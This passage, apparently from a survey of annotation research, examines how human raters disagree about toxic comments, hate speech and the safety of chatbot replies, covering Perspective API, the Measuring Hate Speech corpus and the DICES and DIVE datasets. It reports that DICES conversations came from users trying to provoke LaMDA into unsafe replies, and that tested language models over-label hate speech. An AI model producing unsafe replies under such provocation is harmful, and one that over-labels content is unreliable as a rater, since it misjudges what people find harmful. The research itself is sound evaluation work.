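Raters agreed even less about what made a comment toxic. Kumar and colleagues calculated Fleiss' kappa for the reasons within each group of five raters. The median was 0.10 and the highest was 0.57. The measure is strict. Two raters count as agreeing only if they tick exactly the same reasons, so someone who ticks "insult" disagrees with someone who ticks both "insult" and "profanity".

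The researchers favoured comments that people were likely to dispute, so a random sample from Twitter, Reddit or 4chan would almost certainly contain fewer toxic comments and produce less disagreement than these figures show. The effect on kappa is harder to predict, because raters would also agree more often by chance if nearly every comment were harmless.

### Who rates more comments as toxic

Kumar and colleagues used a regression to find out which people are more likely to rate comments as toxic. It estimates the link between each recorded trait and the ratings while holding the others constant. They counted a rating of "moderately toxic" or higher as toxic.

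The results are odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 25% chance means odds of 1 to 3. The odds ratio for LGBTQ+ raters is 1.64, which would raise those odds to 1.64 to 3, a chance of about 35%. The odds are 64% higher, but the chance is only about ten percentage points higher.

The table applies some of the published ratios to an invented rater who would otherwise have a 25% chance of calling a comment toxic.

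| Trait | Compared with | Odds ratio | 25% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 38% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 35% |
| Past target of similar comments | Not a target | 1.48 | 33% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 31% |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 | 29% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 27% |
| Has seen similar comments | Has not | 0.78 | 21% |

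Women hardly differed from men, or conservatives from liberals. Religion was the strongest predictor in the table, which also conflicts with the usual idea that the people who object to toxic comments are the ones the comments target.

The two results on past experience are hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people who have been targets empathise with other victims, while people who often witness abuse become used to it. But raters answered the questions about experience after labelling the comments, and the researchers acknowledge that the labelling may have influenced the answers. The wording makes this more likely. The question used to measure witnessing toxic content was about having seen comments similar to the ones in the survey, and it did not mention toxicity. A rater who had just judged 20 comments to be ordinary chatter had good reason to answer yes.

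Another survey did not find the same pattern. Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, showed invented hateful posts to 2,622 people in Germany and the United States in 2019. People who had been targets of hate speech, or had witnessed it, were no more likely than others to want the posts or their senders sanctioned. Wanting a sanction differs from finding a comment toxic, so both results can be right, but the link between experience and judgement is not well established.

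The odds ratios, too, apply to comments drawn from this dataset. Real sites have a much larger share of comments that nearly everyone finds harmless, and on those a rater's background can make less difference to the label.

### Perspective API compared with the raters

Kumar and colleagues also tested how well Perspective matched their survey participants. They counted a Perspective score above 0.75 as "toxic" and compared this with the median of each comment's five ratings, using "moderately toxic" as the cut-off. The table combines some of their score bands.

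| Perspective score | Share of the dataset | Verdict matches the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 15% | 95% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 20% | 88% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 30% | 79% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 10% | 37% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 5% | 51% |

These rows give an overall accuracy of about 72%, but that number depends on how the researchers chose the comments, and they warn against using such totals. If 90% of a site's comments scored below 0.3 and the rest were spread over the higher bands in the same proportions as in the dataset, Perspective would be right about 93% of the time with the same accuracy in each band. It would still be wrong about most comments scoring above 0.8, which are the ones a moderator is most likely to act on.

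Many of Perspective's worst errors came from swearing. It gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, while all five raters found the comment not at all toxic. The researchers examined 100 comments that Perspective had scored much too high, and 82% contained profanity. They also examined 100 that it had scored much too low. The largest group of these, 39%, were attacks on minorities, women and LGBTQ+ people.

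Jigsaw adjusted Perspective's scores to a collection in which half the texts were toxic. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a score of 0.9 therefore does not mean that nine readers in ten would find a comment toxic. The scores do not correspond to how common toxicity is, how severe it is or how many raters agree. Part of the gap between Perspective and the raters may come from treating the score as the probability that an ordinary reader would find the comment toxic.

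Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings used to test language models, about 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The table above therefore describes Perspective as it was in 2021 or earlier.

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, and users will get no direct help in moving to another tool, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to score new comments with Perspective or repeat the selection behind the Kumar dataset. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a record. They found no replacement that both keeps fixed versions and clearly defines what it measures.

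### A threshold for each person

If people disagree about toxicity, a site could keep one classifier and let each user choose the score at which the site hides comments. Kumar and colleagues report that such personal thresholds raise accuracy by 86% on average. This is a relative increase, from an unusually low 0.37 to 0.68.

They first looked for the single threshold with the highest F1 score across all raters, using the raters' answers about which comments they would want to see. F1 combines precision (the share of hidden comments that raters wanted hidden) with recall (the share of unwanted comments that the filter caught). It ignores comments that the filter rightly leaves visible, so it can favour a filter that hides almost everything. Thresholds between 0.18 and 0.49 scored highest, with a precision of 0.35 and an accuracy of 0.37.

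The published figures allow a rough comparison with a filter that does nothing. Take 100 ratings and a threshold of 0.18:

- About 91 of the ratings concern comments above the threshold, which the filter hides. At a precision of 0.35, it is right about 32 of them.
- An accuracy of 0.37 means 37 correct decisions in all, so it is right about 5 of the 9 comments it shows and wrong about 4.
- Raters therefore wanted about 32 + 4 = 36 comments hidden and 64 left visible.

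A filter that hid nothing would have been right about 64% of the time. The same calculation for a threshold of 0.49 gives about 57%. An accuracy of 68% is a modest improvement on either figure.

The method also favors the personal thresholds. For anyone who never chose to hide a comment, the researchers set the threshold to 1.0, the maximum, so the filter could hardly make a mistake. For 21.6% of raters, the best threshold was 0, which hides everything. The researchers describe no test on comments that weren't used to choose the thresholds, and with about 20 comments per person, some of the gain probably comes from fitting each threshold to chance patterns. One choice works against the personal thresholds. The researchers selected these for F1 as well, and selecting them for accuracy would have produced a figure at least as high as 0.68.

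The oversampling also affects this comparison. People would want to hide fewer comments on an ordinary site, so a single threshold that hides almost everything would do even worse there, and the relative gain from replacing it could look larger.

Thresholds for whole groups helped less. Setting one for each age group raised accuracy by 20.6%, while setting one for each race lowered it by 2.7%. Similarly, Orlikowski and colleagues found that a model that learned from each rater's own labels did not predict significantly better when it was also given the rater's age, gender, education or sexual orientation. Grouping raters by these traits worked no better than shuffling them into groups at random.

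### Values and identity in later studies

The original regression compared people who had mostly rated different comments. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, used the raw data to compare how different groups judged the same comments. After adjusting for other traits, the predicted chance of wanting a comment removed for everyone was 33% for women and 30% for men, although women did not perceive more toxicity. It was 39% for Asian raters, 35% for Black raters and 33% for Hispanic raters, all higher than for White raters. Lesbian, gay and bisexual raters differed little from others, at 33% against 31%. A dataset that records only toxicity would miss some of these differences, because people who see the same amount of toxicity can disagree about whether to remove a comment.

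Chen and Lee then simulated the effect on moderation. In each run they drew a team of 20 raters and let one randomly chosen member decide on each comment the team had rated. They measured how much this reduced the toxicity each group perceived. As the proportion of men in the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Black and LGB raters benefited least even when the team matched the US population. The simulation uses the same disputed comments, so it shows how the choice of moderators can matter but does not estimate the effect on any real site.

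Values can produce larger differences when a statement touches on them directly. Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer (2026), in *The Relevance of Value Systems for Offensive Language Detection*, wrote 2,532 neutral sentences about 212 controversial topics, including one saying that someone approves of pornography. Americans who identified as committed Christians, conservatives, liberals or ecologically conscious people imagined overhearing each sentence about a friend who shared their values. Five people from each group judged whether it was offensive, and their majority vote became the group's label.

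Of the sentences, 1,339 offended at least one group, but only 152 offended all four. Casino gambling offended mainly Christians, critical race theory offended mainly conservatives, eating meat offended mainly the ecologically conscious, and Fox News offended mainly liberals. When Wiegand and colleagues asked five new people from each group about 200 of the sentences, the new majority votes matched the old ones with a kappa of at least 0.61, so the differences between groups were not just chance. But the researchers had picked topics on which they expected the groups to differ, and the sentences contain no insults. The results therefore show that values can decide what offends people, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary comments.

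When people rate how hateful openly hateful posts are, the content matters much more than the reader's identity. On a 100-point scale, Munzert and colleagues found a gap of 42 points between posts calling for extreme violence and posts expressing moderate discrimination. Ratings differed by 3 points between women and men, and by 6 between people on the left and right.

Identity also explains little of the disagreement about a single text. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of offensiveness and safety ratings, including *D3CODE* (2024), for which 4,309 people in 21 countries rated social media comments. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation between people rating the same item. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two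 people from different groups.

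## Hate speech as a scale: the Measuring Hate Speech corpus

Kumar and colleagues asked raters how toxic a comment was and kept their differing answers. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, instead tried to measure how hateful a comment is on a continuous scale, from support for a group to calls for genocide. In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) use a statistical model to estimate how readily each rater sees hate, and adjust the comments' scores to remove that difference. Their dataset, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, has 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and 11,143 raters.

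### Ten questions about each comment

Raters said whether a comment was "directed at or about" people because of a trait such as race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability. Only those who said yes picked the particular group, such as Muslims or transgender women, and answered questions about how the comment treats that group. Because the wording covers comments about a group as well as attacks on one, the corpus also contains comments that defend or praise people.

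The score combines answers to ten questions, most of which had five possible answers, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The table lists the questions by difficulty, the model's estimate of how hateful a comment must be before raters choose the more hateful answers.

| What the question asks about | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | −2.62 |
| Disrespect | −2.26 |
| Attacking or defending the group | −1.10 |
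| Insult | −0.94 |
| Calling the group inferior | −0.51 |
| Dehumanising the group | 0.61 |
| Humiliation | 0.63 |
| Hate speech (yes, no or unclear) | 0.86 |
| Calling for violence | 2.22 |
| Calling for mass killing | 3.11 |

Comments get scores on the same scale. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech*, comments above 0.5 are roughly hate speech, those below −1 are supportive or oppose hate, and those in between are neutral or ambiguous. "I'm bi. And a good listener if you need a friend" scores −2.99. A comment that swears at an immigrant for not learning the language scores 1.18, and one that wants an ethnic group in Los Angeles deported or killed scores 2.69. A site could set several thresholds on these scores, such as one for warnings and a higher one for removal.

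The single question about hate speech is a poor substitute for the scale. Kennedy and colleagues found that agreement among raters on that question explained only 36% of the variation in the scores. Some researchers still use it. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) took the most common answer for each of 3,000 comments and got 379 ties. The 3,000 comments had only 7,082 votes in total, about 2.4 per comment.

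### Recruiting, linking and screening the raters

Like Kumar and colleagues, Kennedy and colleagues did not sample comments at random, because by the estimate they use, less than 1% of online comments are hate speech. They trained two models on 4,000 comments from a pilot study to predict whether a comment mentioned an identity group and how hateful it was. They then used these predictions to choose far more comments from the hateful and supportive ends of the scale than a random sample would contain.

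The raters were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They earned $7 for rating 26 comments, which took a median of 49 minutes. That is $8.57 an hour, nearly twice the rate for the Kumar ratings. The survey underlined known slurs and named the group each might target, so that answers would depend less on which slurs the raters knew. Over 80% of the raters were white and 56% were women, as Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) report in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*.

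To estimate a rater's strictness, the researchers needed different raters to score some of the same comments. If one person rates only mild comments and another only vicious ones, their averages will differ even if their standards are identical. Each person's batch therefore included six comments from a reference set of 70, chosen as examples of different levels of hatefulness. The other 20 came in five groups of four, and each group went into four people's batches. A rater shared ordinary comments with up to 15 others, and reference comments with hundreds. This overlap connected all the raters and comments in a single network.

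Kennedy and colleagues also looked for careless raters. Every batch had at least six comments (23%) known to mention an identity group, so they excluded raters who identified one in fewer than 20% of their comments. They also excluded raters whose answers were much more erratic or much more uniform than the model predicted. These two tests removed 24% of raters. Further checks, such as those for speed, location and extreme strictness or leniency, brought the total to 31.6%. The public release has 39,565 comments, 7,912 raters and 135,556 rows, each holding one rater's answers about one comment.

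### How the model separates the rater from the comment

The many-facet Rasch model, named after the statistician Georg Rasch, is common in research on essay marking and speaking tests, where a candidate's mark depends partly on the examiner. Here it predicts the odds that a rater chooses one answer, *k*, over the answer just below it, *k* − 1:

log [p(k) / p(k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τ(k)

- θ is the comment's score. A more hateful comment makes the higher answer more likely.
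- δ is the question's difficulty, as in the table above.
- α is the rater term, which the researchers call severity.
- τ(k) is the step difficulty, or how hard it is to move up to this particular answer, for example from "agree" to "strongly agree".

Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, answer a yes-or-no question about a comment whose score is 1.5. The question has a difficulty of 0.6 and, because it has only one step, a step difficulty of 0. Ana's rater term is −1 and Ben's is 1.

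| Rater | Log odds of "yes" | Odds | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.5 − 0.6 + 1 = 1.9 | 6.7 | 87% |
| Ben | 1.5 − 0.6 − 1 = −0.1 | 0.9 | 48% |

Ben has the larger rater term and is less likely to call the comment hateful. This makes "severity" a confusing name for the term. A severe examiner gives low marks, but here a low mark means the rater saw little hate, so the most "severe" raters are the most tolerant of the comments. The dataset card describes the severity column only as the rater's "estimated survey interpretation bias", so users should check its direction against the ratings.

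In practice, the model estimates each comment's score from the raters' answers. If several raters like Ana split evenly over one comment and several like Ben split evenly over another, voting would produce a tie in both cases. In the model, an even split means log odds of 0, which puts the first comment at 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 and the second at 0.6 + 1 = 1.6. On the Berkeley scale, the first is neutral or ambiguous and the second is hate speech, because even people who rarely see hate were divided over it.

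This method works even when raters disagree, as long as each is consistent. Sachdeva and colleagues found rather little agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, was below 0.5 on all ten questions. Some of the disagreement came from the answer options, since raters could not reliably distinguish five levels of agreement with the claim that a comment calls for genocide. Merging options raised agreement on every question.

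Kennedy and colleagues argue that estimating each rater's strictness makes inter-rater agreement unnecessary as a test of quality. They report a reliability of 0.94 out of 1 for the comment scores, but add that a model allowing for dependence between ratings of the same comment would estimate reliability more accurately.

### One number for each rater

Ana's log odds of choosing the more hateful answer are always 2 higher than Ben's, so her odds are about 7.4 times his. The model assumes that this ratio is the same whether a comment is about women, Muslims or white people. If Ben sees hatred of men more readily than hatred of women, his single rater term averages the two tendencies. His answers will also fit the model poorly, which is one of the grounds for excluding a rater. If nearly all the raters are slow to notice hatred of some group, comments about that group get lower scores, because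 the model corrects only for differences between raters.

Kennedy and colleagues expected part of this problem. They noted in 2020 that some raters might be harsher on sexist comments, for example, and proposed further tests. Two years later, several of the same researchers ran such tests on raters' racial identities in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022). They also replaced the term "bias" with "sensitivity", because "bias" implies that a correct label exists.

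Two reference comments show the pattern. Black raters found an insult aimed at a Black person more disrespectful, humiliating and hateful than white raters did, but the two groups agreed on how violent it was. Women found a comment about female comedians more insulting than men did, though both groups generally said it was not hate speech. A dataset with only a yes-or-no hate speech label would not have recorded this difference between women and men.

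Sachdeva and colleagues estimated each person's rater term twice, once from comments targeting Black people and once from comments targeting white people, and could compare the two for 4,276 raters. The median Black rater's odds of choosing a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high for comments targeting Black people as for equally hateful comments targeting white people. For the median white rater, the ratio was 0.97, or almost no difference. Individuals in both groups varied widely.

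Liberals were also more inclined than conservatives to see hate in comments targeting Black people, and women were more inclined than men. Kumar and colleagues had found hardly any difference between these groups in how often they called comments toxic. The results may differ because the two studies asked different questions, but averaging over all comments can also hide a difference that depends on whom the comments target.

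A further analysis covered 55,603 ratings and eight racial groups, including "other". White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters were all more likely to see hate in comments targeting their own group. Latinx raters showed no clear tendency, and the remaining groups were small. Evidence for individual raters was weaker: when the researchers gave every rater a separate adjustment for each target group, they could not distinguish most adjustments from zero. The analysis included at most about six comments per rater, which is enough to find a tendency across thousands of raters but rarely enough to establish one for an individual.

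The researchers respond to the objection by keeping the Rasch model and adding terms to it. These terms measure raters' leanings, but whether to correct those leanings is a moral and political choice. Sachdeva and colleagues regard greater sensitivity as desirable when it protects marginalised groups, and reject it when it reinforces white supremacy. They suggest training majority-group raters to notice more hatred, so that targeted groups do not have to label all the hatred against themselves. The publicly released score includes only the single correction for each rater.

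Another way around the problem is to give each rater several scores. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) had 857 American adults label the same 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each of eight groups. They fitted a separate Rasch model for each group, so every rater had eight scores. Raters were more inclined to see hate speech in posts about groups they considered competent. Each extra point of perceived competence, on an eight-point scale, was associated with 3% more hate speech labels. Perceived warmth made no significant difference. Earlier raters had disagreed about these posts, so the link may be weaker for more obvious hate speech.

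Researchers who study raters in the Berkeley corpus need to use each rater's ten answers rather than the finished score, which is the same for everyone who rated a comment. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, examined 44,813 ratings of comments targeting people of colour and reported that white raters and raters of colour responded to somewhat different language. The effect accounts for 1.9% of the variation that their model otherwise leaves unexplained. But they appear to have used the finished score. If so, their result reflects which comments each group happened to rate and gives little evidence of how the groups judged them.

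### Language models on the same scale

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to label text, and the Rasch model can treat a language model as another rater. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) asked nine language models the corpus's ten questions. They fixed the comment scores and question difficulties at their values from human raters, then estimated a rater term for each language model from its answers about the 70 reference comments.

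All nine models rated comments as more hateful than the median human rater did. GPT-5.4 was closest to the median, with a rater term of −0.18. GPT-OSS 120B was at −0.76, which makes its odds of choosing an answer indicating more hate about 1.8 times those of GPT-5.4, and Llama 3.3 70B was lower still. In a wider set of 33 models, those that scored higher on a general capability index tended to be closer to the human median (correlation 0.52).

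A single number doesn't fully describe how a language model rates comments either. On the question about hate speech, every model answered "yes" more readily than its overall rater term predicted. On dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the models generally answered "yes" less readily than predicted. For example, 65% of people but only two of the nine models said that the comment telling an immigrant to learn the language was dehumanising. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read the extreme questions literally but apply the label "hate speech" to almost any negative language near the name of a group, perhaps because of their safety training.

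The order of the questions also affected the models' answers. When the researchers put the genocide question first and the sentiment question last, the four least capable models became significantly less likely to choose hateful answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds fell by nearly half.

The models agreed with one another more than people did on nine of the ten questions, so a panel of models would not capture some of the disagreement found in a panel of people. The models could also agree without using the answer options sensibly. Their alpha for the violence question was 0.76, but the steps between its five answers were out of order, with some higher answers easier to reach than the ones below them.

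Sachdeva and Boudol used a larger set of 5,990 comments to test whether the models treated target groups differently. They found a significant leaning in 82 of 126 model-group pairs. Relative to the corpus's scores, which came from mostly white American raters, all nine models identified hate more readily in comments targeting Muslims, and most identified it less readily in comments targeting gay people. We cannot tell from this comparison whether the models identify hatred of Muslims too readily or the raters did not identify it readily enough.

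## Safety of chatbot replies: DICES

In DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), raters judge a chatbot's replies, whereas the comments in the Kumar ratings and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus were written by people. Aroyo and colleagues, most of them at Google, built DICES to find out whether different groups of people differ in what they consider safe, so it has few conversations but unusually many ratings of each.

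### Two samples of hostile conversations

The conversations come from a pool of about 8,000 in which people tried to provoke LaMDA, a Google chatbot, into an undesirable or unsafe reply. None is longer than five turns. Aroyo and colleagues drew two samples from this pool.

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 173 (93 in India, 80 in the US) | 123, all in the US |
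| Excluded for poor work | 13 | 19 |
| Ratings per conversation | 60 to 70 | 123, or 104 after exclusions |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Intended comparison | Between countries | Between ethnic and age groups |

Each rater in DICES-990 saw only some of the conversations, while every rater in DICES-350 rated all 350. Differences between groups in DICES-350 therefore cannot result from the groups having seen different conversations. At the median time of two minutes per conversation, the full set would take one rater nearly 12 hours.

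The plan for DICES-350 was to recruit 120 people, ten in each combination of three age groups (Gen Z, millennials, and Gen X or older) and four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latine and white). After exclusions, the ethnic groups were fairly even, with 21 Asian, 23 Black, 22 Latine and 25 white raters, plus 13 multiracial raters who were not in the plan. Aroyo and colleagues report less even age groups, with 49 raters from Gen Z, 28 millennials and 27 from Gen X or older.

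The combinations are even more uneven. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the cells meant to hold ten people hold between 2 and 18. It also lists 42 people in the oldest age group, whereas Aroyo and colleagues report only 31 even before the exclusions. Anyone comparing age groups should recount them from the data.

Aroyo and colleagues excluded raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, add that raters' work was also inspected if they disagreed with others unusually often, which fits poorly with the dataset's aim of preserving disagreement. The exclusions from DICES-350 affected some groups more than others, removing 14 of 61 men but 5 of 62 women, and 6 of 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latine raters.

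### One "yes" makes a reply unsafe

Raters read the whole conversation and judged the chatbot's last reply. They first said whether they could understand the conversation. In DICES-350, they then answered 16 questions in five categories.

| Category | Questions | What counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 8 | Could directly help someone cause serious, immediate harm to people or animals |
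| Unfair bias | 4 | Incites hatred against a person or group |
| Misinformation | 1 | Contains theories that are demonstrably false or outdated |
| Political affiliation | 1 | Engages in or plays down a controversial topic |
| Company policy | 2 | Brings up polarising topics, or promotes brands, celebrities or products |

Raters could answer each question "yes", "no" or "unsure". Aroyo and colleagues combined each rater's answers into one overall label for the reply. The label is "unsafe" if any answer is "yes", "unsure" if there is no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and "safe" only if every answer is "no". This rule ignores severity, so a reply that recommends a brand of trainers gets the same overall label as one that explains how to hurt an animal.

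The rule also magnifies small mistakes. Suppose a reply is harmless, and a rater has a 2% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question, independently of the others. The chance of at least one wrong "yes" is

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28

so this rater, who is right 98% of the time on every question, would label about 28% of harmless replies unsafe. With the 24 questions of DICES-990 the figure would be about 38%, so the overall labels in the two samples are not strictly comparable. Nobody knows the real rate of slips. They are probably not independent either, since a tired rater may make several in the same conversation, and that spoils fewer labels than the same number of slips spread over many.

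A large panel hides most of these errors. If each rater had a 28% chance of mislabelling a harmless reply, a majority of 104 raters would almost never mislabel it, but a majority of three would about 19% of the time. The difference matters because Aroyo and colleagues recommend drawing small groups of raters from DICES to imitate ordinary labelling projects.

Two raters can also agree on "unsafe" for unrelated reasons, one because of misinformation and the other because of bias. The rule complicates comparisons with language models too. *SimBench* turns DICES-990 into 27,748 questions for models, covering several dimensions of safety. Some ask whether the reply is unsafe overall for any reason, a question the human raters never answered. Their overall label comes from 24 separate answers, so they had 24 opportunities to say "yes" where a model has one.

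In DICES-350, the 104 remaining raters produced 36,400 overall labels, of which 60.7% were "safe", 33.1% "unsafe" and 6.2% "unsure". These shares are a poor guide to how often a chatbot gives unsafe replies in normal use, because the people talking to it were trying to make it fail, and Aroyo and colleagues chose the sample so that half of the conversations already had an "unsafe" label from earlier rating.

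### Which groups see safety alike

In one conversation, the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when they return. Of the 104 raters, 61 labelled the reply unsafe and 35 safe. About 70% of Black raters called it unsafe. Homan and colleagues report that 36% of white raters did, while Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023) give 44% in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*. At either rate, an all-white panel would probably not have produced a majority for "unsafe".

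Prabhakaran and colleagues tested whether the groups differ in general, rather than only in one conversation, using a group association index. The index divides the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with everyone else. They measured both with chance-corrected statistics in the same family as Krippendorff's alpha. An index above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders, below 1 means they agree less, and 1 means that belonging to the group makes no difference.

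To test whether an index could have arisen by chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters without changing the ratings, then recalculated the index. They repeated this many times and checked how often a random group of the same size produced a value as extreme as the real one. The results for six groups were statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

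| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| All Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Neither age nor gender mattered on its own. White raters as a whole had an unremarkable index of 0.91, despite the contrast between white men and white women. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the white men's agreement with one another to their choosing "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe".

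Agreement is low in every row, including among white men. Testing about 20 groups at the 5% threshold would produce roughly one false positive on average, so six significant results are more than chance would normally produce. But only the result for white men remains significant after correcting for the number of tests, and it is based on nine people.

The ranking also depends on the measure. Among ethnic groups, Latine raters agree with each other most by Krippendorff's alpha, but white raters come first when agreement is measured as the share of a group that chose its most common label. This is probably because people who nearly always answer "safe" will often match, and alpha discounts such matches.

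Homan and colleagues asked which combinations of traits make someone more likely to answer "unsafe". They pooled both parts of DICES, for a total of 252 raters and 101,286 overall labels. Like the Rasch model behind the Measuring Hate Speech scores, their multilevel model estimates a separate baseline for each rater and each conversation. It also estimates the effects of ethnicity, gender, age and education. In the intersectional version, the effect of being a woman, for example, can differ between ethnic groups.

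Ethnicity alone made no clear difference for most groups, and the evidence for gender alone was weak, but the two together mattered more. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than white men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than white raters of either sex. Indigenous raters reacted most strongly to severity. Their estimated chance of answering "unsafe" rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones, while for white raters it rose by 11 percentage points.

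There were only ten Indigenous raters, and Homan and colleagues sometimes divide them further. They report that Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education were 3.12 times as likely as white raters to call content unsafe. The 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so the data are compatible with anything from a slightly lower chance to a much higher one.

Compared with white raters, South Asian raters were much more likely to answer "unsafe" in DICES-350 than in the first round of DICES-990 (an estimated ratio of 3.31). Homan and colleagues suspect the reason is greater sensitivity to harmful content, but their model has no term for country. Many of the South Asian raters in DICES-990 presumably lived in India, while everyone in DICES-350 lived in the United States, so the change may partly reflect a difference between the two countries. The paper also contradicts itself on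 age, stating in one place that older raters gave fewer "safe" labels and in another that younger raters gave more "unsafe" ones.

Homan and colleagues conclude that demographics play a powerful role in how people perceive safety, but it is unclear how much of the variation is due to demographics alone. In their model, demographic traits and the round of data collection together account for 28% to 30% of the variation, and the largest differences were between rounds. Adding interactions between traits hardly improved the model, which explained about 60% of the variation either way.

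### When experts and the crowd disagree

DICES-350 also has labels from Google's trust and safety experts, who write guidelines for raters. One expert labelled each conversation and five others checked the result. Wang and colleagues compared these labels with the majority vote of the 104 raters.

| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Crowd majority: safe** | 46% | 30% |
| **Crowd majority: unsafe** | 4% | 20% |

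The experts and the crowd majority differ on 119 of the 350 conversations (34%). The experts called half of all conversations unsafe and the crowd 24%, so they would agree on 50% by chance. The observed 66% agreement therefore gives a Cohen's kappa of only 0.32. Wang and colleagues compared the experts with individual raters instead of the majority and got 0.20 on a similar measure. The one-"yes" rule cannot explain why the crowd was more lenient, because it makes the crowd's labels more likely to be "unsafe".

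Much of the gap concerns bias. The experts cited bias based on inherited attributes, such as race, in 24.6% of conversations, against an average of 11.6% for the crowd. They cited bias related to gender or sexuality in 11.5%, against 2.8% for the crowd. The crowd more often objected to harmful advice and to the chatbot tolerating abuse directed at itself. Both groups cited company policy about equally often, but largely for different conversations. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.13 on policy, compared with 0.40 on political content.

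Some of the disagreement may come from uncertainty about what to judge. In one conversation the user accuses immigrant housekeepers of stealing and mocks their speech, and the chatbot ends with a bland remark about translation. The experts rated the conversation's severity as extreme, but 43% of the crowd called it safe and 49% unsafe. Wang and colleagues point out that the severity rating covers the whole conversation, while the safety labels concern only the last reply.

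Another case shows why it is hard to say whether the experts or the crowd are right. A user chatting about the Fourth of July mentions setting off fireworks, and the chatbot responds enthusiastically. The experts labelled this unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods, although the rules differ between US states. There is an answer to whether the reply breaks Google's policy, and the experts are best placed to know it, because the crowd had only brief questions to go on and did not know how the company interprets its rules. But knowing the policy does not settle whether the reply endangers anyone.

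In the other case, a user asks why Asian people are "so scrawny". The chatbot replies that it may not be the best person to ask, and asks why the user wants to know. The experts saw bias, while 70 of the 104 raters saw nothing unsafe. Both judgements can be defended, since the chatbot neither repeats nor endorses the stereotype, but also doesn't challenge it and invites the user to go on. Counting votes is a poor way to decide, because only 21 of the raters were Asian and the result would have been the same even if all of them had objected.

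Wang and colleagues do not call either side correct. They attribute the difference to expertise, since the experts know the company's policies and the raters know from experience what hurts people like them. They suggest taking ground truth from the experts on policy and from the raters on social norms. A later version of the work, *A Case for Moving Beyond “Gold Data” in AI Safety Evaluation* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), argues for treating other perspectives as legitimate alternatives to the expert label.

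This division works well for the fireworks and less well for the stereotype, which involves both policy and experience. White raters agreed with the experts slightly less than the other ethnic groups did (0.16, against 0.20 to 0.22), mainly because they chose "safe" more often, so we can't assume that the experts represent a privileged outlook and the crowd a diverse one. Google published nothing about the experts' own backgrounds, so nobody can separate the effect of those backgrounds from the effect of their training.

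A language model can track the crowd's average without resolving any of this. *Annotation alignment* (2024) found that GPT-4's ratings correlated more closely with the share of raters who called a conversation unsafe than the median rater's did. This is easier than it sounds. Averaging smooths out each person's leanings and slips, so a model that gives moderate ratings can match the average better than most of the raters do. A model that followed the crowd would still be wrong about the stereotype conversation by the experts' standard.

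### Images and raters in other countries

Several of the researchers behind DICES later applied its approach to images. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 written prompts, each paired with the image a model generated from it. The pairs come from a public challenge in which people tried to make image generators produce something unsafe.

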